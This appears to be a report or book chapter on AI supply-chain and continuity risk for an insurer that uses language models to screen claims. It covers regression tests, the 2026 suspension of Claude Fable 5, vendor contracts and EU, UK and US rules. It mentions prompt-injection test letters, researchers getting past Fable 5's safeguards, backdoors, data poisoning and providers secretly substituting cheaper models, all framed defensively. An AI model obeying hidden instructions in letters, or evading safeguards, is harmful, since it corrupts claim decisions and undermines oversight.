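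A *regression test* checks whether a change has made anything worse. The insurer keeps a fixed set of old claims with known outcomes, runs both versions on them, and looks at the claims where they disagree. Suppose the old version was right about 360 of 400 claims and the new one is right about 352. The new version corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the totals are weak evidence that the new version is worse. But if 15 of the 20 new mistakes are on whiplash claims, the insurer has a specific problem to investigate before it switches.

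The test set should also include letters with hidden instructions, because a version that is better at judging claims may be worse at resisting prompt injection. The insurer can run the same set every week on a pinned version to catch unannounced changes.

In version A the insurer avoids these surprises by keeping the same weights. In version B it may be able to postpone an update to the installed product, but it would then miss security fixes.

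### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

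Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that the Commerce Department sent it. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Access through the large cloud platforms was to follow.

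A British insurer could have done nothing to keep its access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, says that companies need to consider whether to check the nationality of people who use AI. Such checks might let American users keep a model during a similar order, but the insurer's British staff would still lose it.

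The damage was probably modest, since few companies would have come to depend on a model within three days. Customers could also go back to one of Anthropic's older models. The same order against a model that insurers had used for a year would have caused much more disruption.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had added a classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often than before.

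BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the drops on requests going to Opus 4.8 instead. Nobody has independently verified these scores, but Anthropic's account confirms that a customer could ask for Fable 5 and get an answer from another model.

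Pinning the weights would not have prevented this, because the change was in a filter around the model. An insurer that sells cover against hacking might notice such a change sooner than others, because the filter could mistake a letter describing how criminals entered a policyholder's network for a request for help with an attack. The insurer would need regression tests that include those letters.

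Moving to a new model can change the privacy terms too. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An insurer that depended on zero data retention would have had to choose between that protection and the newer model.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also end a service for commercial reasons. The coding tool Cursor let its users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November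 as the cutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. By 2 December, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. That day, the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product and added newer ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

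Cursor's customers all kept their access, but for more than three months they had to plan for the possibility of losing it. A company that moved to another tool in October turned out not to have needed to, but it couldn't have known that at the time. These customers had no contract with OpenAI covering their use through Cursor. The insurer would be in the same position if its fraud-detection vendor relied on another company's model and a competitor of that company bought the vendor.

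Cursor was less exposed than the announcement suggested. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) notes that users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would not have worked with autocomplete, background agents and several other features. A buyer who expects to use its own API key should first check which features would keep working.

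### Fallbacks

The insurer's best fallback depends on what has failed. Going back to an older Anthropic model was enough in June, but a customer that loses its whole contract needs another supplier.

| Fallback | What it protects against | What could still stop it | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Withdrawal of one model | A provider outage or a cancelled contract | Test it and set its thresholds |
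| A second provider | Loss of the first provider | A shared cloud company, or an order covering both | Open an account and review how the provider handles data |
| An open-weight copy on the insurer's machines | Loss of every provider | Failure of those machines | Maintain, secure and test the machines |
| Claims handlers | Loss of every model | More claims than they can read | Train staff and decide which claims come first |

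Switching to a second provider is usually the quickest way to restore full service, but it helps only if the same event doesn't affect both providers. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each provider's outages come from a cloud company they share, both are down together for more than nine hours a year.

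The same government decision may also affect two American providers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A British insurer would therefore get more protection from a second provider in a country other than the US, provided it can lawfully send claimants' data there.

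The insurer can't send its existing prompt to the second provider and apply the same rules to the answers, because a score of 30 from one model may indicate as much risk as a 45 from another. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warns that prompts, tools and tests that work with only one provider leave the user dependent on it. The insurer can keep its prompts, tools and tests in its own software and run its regression tests on both models every month. It should also send the second provider a small share of real claims, since an unused account may have an expired key or a usage limit far too low for an emergency.

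If the insurer has its own copy of an open-weight model, it can keep using the model even if a provider stops hosting it. The copy may be weaker than the best closed models, and the insurer has to protect it as it would any in-house model. If buying enough machines for an emergency costs too much, the insurer can keep the weights and a tested installation, then rent machines when it needs them. It would have to accept a delay and the risk that other companies are looking for machines at the same time.

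An insurer that uses an open-weight model for its everyday scoring can also move to another host without changing the model, and can use the published weights to test whether each host is serving that model. But fraudsters can download the same model and practise on it.

Claims handlers are the only fallback that needs no model, but there are rarely enough of them. If each letter takes ten minutes, 2,000 letters a day would need about 45 people working full-time. If the insurer could spare ten, they would read 5,400 of the 24,000 letters over the 12 working days that Fable 5 was unavailable, leaving 18,600 waiting. The insurer could have the handlers read only large or unusual claims and use a simple rule for the others, as long as that rule keeps a cap on automatic payments.

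Whichever fallback takes over, the software should record which model or person assessed each claim. A weaker model may approve claims that the usual one would have flagged, and the insurer will want to recheck those when normal service returns.

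## What should a buyer ask for, and what does the law require?

A tested fallback prepares the insurer for a supplier's failure. Before signing, the insurer can also check how the supplier protects data and models, and get the supplier's promises in writing. Most of the evidence the insurer can ask for comes from the supplier.

### Questionnaires and certificates

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to start. The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated its supply-chain guidance in March 2026, and agencies from seven other countries co-signed it. It contains ten questions, such as how the vendor ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. A vendor could answer all ten by saying that it follows industry best practice. A buyer will learn more by asking for specifics, such as which data sources the vendor rejected last year, or who can currently replace the product's weights and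 what record that would leave.

The answers show only what the vendor was willing to write down. The insurer can make them more useful by attaching them to the contract, so that a false answer breaches it.

An audit certificate adds an outsider's opinion. In a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm examines a supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate means the supplier manages information security as that standard requires, within a stated scope. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI, but Zhou and colleagues find that it addresses most security goals only at the management level.

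The insurer should first check what each certificate or report covers. A certificate may cover a supplier's older products but not its AI service, and a SOC 2 report may exclude the supplier's subcontractors. Notion had both certifications when its customers' conversations leaked from Fireworks AI.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use, test results and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often, and were much less likely to fill in the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a buyer needs most.

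Large commercial developers also leave gaps in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Both studies measured what developers disclosed, and those disclosures may not be accurate.

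An *AI bill of materials* (AI BOM) is a list, usually machine-readable, of the models, datasets and software in a system. The table shows what an AI BOM for the product in version B might contain.

| Entry | Details | How the insurer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash | Find out whether the product uses a model with a newly reported backdoor |
| Training data | Source and collection date | Check whether a known poisoning attack could have affected it |
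| Software libraries | Exact version of each | Search for a compromised release, such as those of LiteLLM |
| Outside services | Company and purpose | Find out who else receives claim letters |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) or equivalent documentation, but buyers may struggle to get one. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, describes AI BOMs as an emerging field. Ordinary software bills of materials are more established, but he points out that they don't cover models or datasets. He suggests that a fraud-detection company write its own list and use a script to check it against approved components.

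A list can also be incomplete or wrong, even if it is digitally signed. The Australian guidance explains that a hash can show that a file matches what its source published, but not that the published file was clean. In version C the insurer never receives the weights, so it has no file to compare with the hash.

The best-performing product is sometimes poorly documented. Sotiropoulos imagines a fraud-detection vendor that finds a model on a public hub with a lower false-alarm rate than any alternative. The model has no model card, and its developer can't supply more information. The vendor uses it anyway, but records its reasons, scans the file for malicious code, tests how well the model resists attacks and tries it first on low-risk cases. It also brings in former members of the model's development team to help with testing, and tells the customers in the trial about the missing documentation.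 A less careful vendor might not tell its customers, so the insurer should ask which parts of the product lack documentation.

### Testing before signing

The insurer can test the product itself. Suppose the vendor says its product catches 90% of false claims. The insurer runs the product on 200 old claims known to be false, and it catches 164, or 82%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the product probably performs worse on this insurer's claims than the vendor's figure suggests. The vendor may have reported its figure honestly but tested the product on easier claims.

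The result is also weak because the insurer knows only about the fraud it has already discovered, so a product that was good at finding other kinds would get no credit for it. If the insurer also tests the product on claims it believes to be genuine, the bribed handler's false labels would count against the product each time it correctly flagged one of the gang's claims. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such a comparison is invalid if someone has compromised the reference data.

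Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the insurer tests the language model in version C with 300 letters that contain hidden instructions, and none of them changes a score. If such letters really succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1% for letters like these. An attacker who tries other wording may succeed more often, and ordinary test letters are unlikely to contain the trigger for a backdoor.

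### What official guidance asks of each side

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles for securing AI systems. It is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the Code in April 2025. In December it adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a full European standard with nearly the same provisions. The standard is not law, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

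The standard gives most duties to "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who deploy one. In version B the vendor is the developer and the insurer is the operator. In version A the insurer is both, and probably in version C too, because there it builds the application around the provider's model. The table treats the supplier as the developer and the buyer as the operator.

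| Subject | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must test for security before release; should share the findings | Must test before deployment, with the supplier's support |
| Documentation | Must record where public training data came from; should give buyers its documentation | Must vet the supplier, and justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model |
| Use of data | Must tell the buyer how it will use, access and store data | Must pass this on to the people who use the system |
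| Updates | Must announce security updates; should offer previews and versioned APIs | Must tell users before a model changes |
| Incidents | Must have a response plan; should help users during an incident | Must have a response plan; should help users during an incident |

Under the standard, the supplier has many firm duties, but several of the disclosures a buyer needs are only recommended. A supplier could withhold its test findings and the sources of its training data and still meet every requirement. The buyer would still have to vet the supplier and test the product. To get these disclosures reliably, the insurer has to write them into the contract.

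The UK government also says that the Code probably does not cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them, so some resellers may be excluded.

The Australian guidance advises organisations that buy or build AI, so it affects suppliers mainly through their customers' demands. It tells buyers to identify subcontractors and make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It suggests contract terms that restrict training on the buyer's data, keep that data separate in the cloud provider's storage, allow audits and require continuity of service.

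NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, similarly suggests checking contracts for arbitrary termination and unauthorised data collection, and stating in them who is liable for incidents and for changes in the model over time. Zhou and colleagues note that the profile does not list resource abuse among its risks. A buyer that relied on it alone might overlook the risk of stolen keys.

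### Contract terms

The table lists draft terms for the failures described so far. The last column shows what the insurer can do if the supplier refuses. The time limits are examples, not legal requirements.

| What can go wrong | Term in plain words | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier trains on claim letters | The supplier will use our data only to provide this service, and not to train or test models for anyone else. | Remove personal details before sending letters |
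| Intruders find old letters | The supplier will delete each letter and answer within 24 hours, including any copies made for testing or analysis. | Send fewer details and delete uploaded files promptly |
| A breach notice comes too late | The supplier will tell us within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has reached our data or keys. | Replace keys every month and watch for unusual use |
| A new model or filter changes the scores | The supplier will give us a month's notice and a test version before it changes the model, its filters or its default settings. | Run regression tests more often |
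| Nobody finds a weakness | We may test the service's security from our own account, within agreed limits. | Ask for an independent tester's findings |
| An unknown company receives the data | The supplier will name every subcontractor that receives our data, and give us 30 days to object to a new one. | Assume that others hold copies and limit what it sends |
| A thief uses the insurer's key | The supplier will reject requests above our spending cap, or bear their cost. | Use prepaid credit and separate keys |
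| The supplier ends the service | The supplier will give us six months' notice and let us export our data, prompts and settings. | Keep a second supplier ready |
| Data remains after the contract ends | Within 30 days, the supplier will delete our data, fine-tuned models and keys, and confirm this in writing. | Delete what it can and cancel every key |
| A cheaper model answers | The supplier will state the exact model and version in each response, and keep records that our auditor can inspect. | Compare the answers with those of the genuine model |

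The month's notice follows Sotiropoulos, who recommends telling users about a model update at least a month ahead and letting them test it for at least a month. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so for emergencies the contract could require same-day notice and a description of what changed. With that notice, an insurer could have rerun its tests immediately when the new filter was added to Claude Fable 5.

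The supplier's deadline for reporting a breach to the insurer should start when the supplier suspects one, not when it finishes investigating. Under EU and UK data-protection law, the insurer normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The insurer also can't warn claimants to watch for fraud until it knows about the breach.

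A supplier that promises to delete data may still keep it. Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping Notion's data, but intruders still found conversations from Notion's customers at Fireworks. The insurer can check by sending the supplier a letter about an invented person with an unusual name, then asking it a month later to search all its systems for that name. This could reveal an honest mistake, such as a forgotten copy in a testing dataset, but a dishonest supplier could report that it found nothing.

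Even if the insurer proves a breach of contract, it may recover little money. If the contract caps compensation at a year's fees, the insurer that spends £250 a month on scoring letters could recover at most £3,000, which would not pay for many letters to affected claimants. It should ask for a higher cap on losses from data breaches, and should not rely on compensation in place of its own precautions.

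### How much a small buyer can negotiate

In an example from Sotiropoulos, a company building a chatbot asks its model provider for contract terms on encryption, data isolation, retention and training. The provider refuses, so the company moves to one that offers them. This works only if a suitable competitor exists and the company can afford to switch.

Small buyers have good reason to doubt they could do the same, because a provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to rewrite its contract for one that spends £250 a month. The guidance makes some allowance for size. Australia's page is for large organisations and government, and Sotiropoulos marks some measures, such as adopting a formal supply-chain framework, as not applicable to small organisations.

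A small buyer can still choose among standard contracts. The same model may be available from its developer and from a large cloud platform, with different terms on data retention or location. Some protections, such as a spending cap, are settings, and others come with a more expensive plan. Audit rights and higher compensation are harder to get without a large budget.

If a supplier processes personal data on the insurer's behalf, EU and UK data-protection law also requires a contract with certain minimum terms. The supplier must follow the insurer's documented instructions, get permission before using subcontractors, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. Suppliers usually include these duties in their standard terms, often in a weak form. For example, a supplier may list its subcontractors on a web page and give a customer that objects to a new one no option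 but to cancel the service.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that puts its own system into service under its own name is also a provider. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act can apply to a British insurer if it uses a system's output in the EU, for example to decide claims from customers in Ireland.

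The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess risk or set prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Screening claims for fraud is not on the list, so the insurer's system is probably not high-risk in any version. The table shows what the insurer's role would be if it built, bought or called a system to set health-insurance premiums instead.

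| Version | Insurer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A: own model | Provider and deployer | Usually neither, if it supplies only software libraries |
| B: installed product | Deployer | Provider of the system |
| C: cloud language model | Provider of the system, and deployer | Provider of the general-purpose model |

The provider of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, document how it works, show that it meets the Act's requirements and give deployers instructions. Zhou and colleagues point out that Article 15 also requires such systems to resist poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose.

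Under Article 25, a buyer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- It puts its own name on the system. For example, the insurer offers the vendor's premium-setting product to brokers under the insurer's brand.
- It makes a substantial modification. The insurer might retrain the product in a way that the vendor's original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether it complies with the Act.
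- It changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The insurer might start using a claims-fraud score to set people's health premiums.

The insurer then takes on the provider's duties for that system, although after rebranding a contract can allocate them differently. The original provider has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer should look for such a statement before it buys, because it could otherwise become responsible for documenting a model whose maker doesn't have to help.

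In version C, the model's developer has separate duties. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build systems on them. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

The duties for high-risk systems start later than first planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as health-insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, a buyer that wants the same information from its vendor generally has to get it through the contract.

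### Rules for financial firms and governments

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required most EU insurers and banks to secure certain contract terms, whatever kind of model they use. Their contracts with technology suppliers must cover where the supplier processes data, when it can use subcontractors and how the firm gets its data back if the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, which for an insurer would probably include paying claims, the firm also needs audit rights and an exit plan.

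European supervisors can also oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None specialises in language models, though a company that does may run its models on a listed supplier's machines. Britain has had similar rules since January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. In both systems the insurer is still responsible for managing its own suppliers.

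These rules give smaller financial firms some bargaining power. A cloud company that wants banks as customers has to offer terms that satisfy the banks' regulators, and a small insurer can ask for the same terms. Under DORA, several firms can also share the cost of auditing a supplier they all use.

US federal agencies must follow M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, for contracts they put out for bids from October 2025. These contracts must bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one vendor, for example with terms for moving data and models elsewhere. A second memorandum, M-26-04, from December 2025, tells agencies to ask language-model vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. It is mainly about political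 neutrality, but the documents can also help with a security review. Neither memorandum binds a private insurer, but a supplier that already offers these terms to the government will find it harder to claim that it can't offer them to an insurer.

### No duty to prove which model answered

Article 15 and the supply-chain guidance are meant to keep malicious data and components out of a system, but they do not help the insurer find out whether a provider is running the model it sold. Zhou and colleagues compared their list of security goals with seven groups of frameworks: two lists of threats from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance's guides, NIST's framework and profile, ISO 42001, the EU AI Act, and China's rules for generative AI. None requires providers to give customers a way to check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill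 is correct.

A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model may still be breaking its contract. But the customer has to prove it, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

ETSI's standard, which was not in the comparison, only partly fills the gap. It requires developers to publish hashes of any model components they hand over, so that the recipient can check them. This works for the buyer of an installed product, but Sotiropoulos marks the requirement as not applicable for a company that calls a model through an API. He suggests that a developer give hashes to a cloud platform that hosts its model as a reseller. The reseller could then check that it had received the right weights, but its customers would have to trust it to run them.

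Zhou and colleagues propose logs that record which model, settings and policies produced each answer. Customers and regulators could inspect these logs without seeing other people's data. A provider could falsify its logs, so an auditor would need to compare them with something the provider can't easily change, such as an attestation report from the hardware. The insurer can already ask for such records in its contract, but no framework in the comparison requires a provider to agree.
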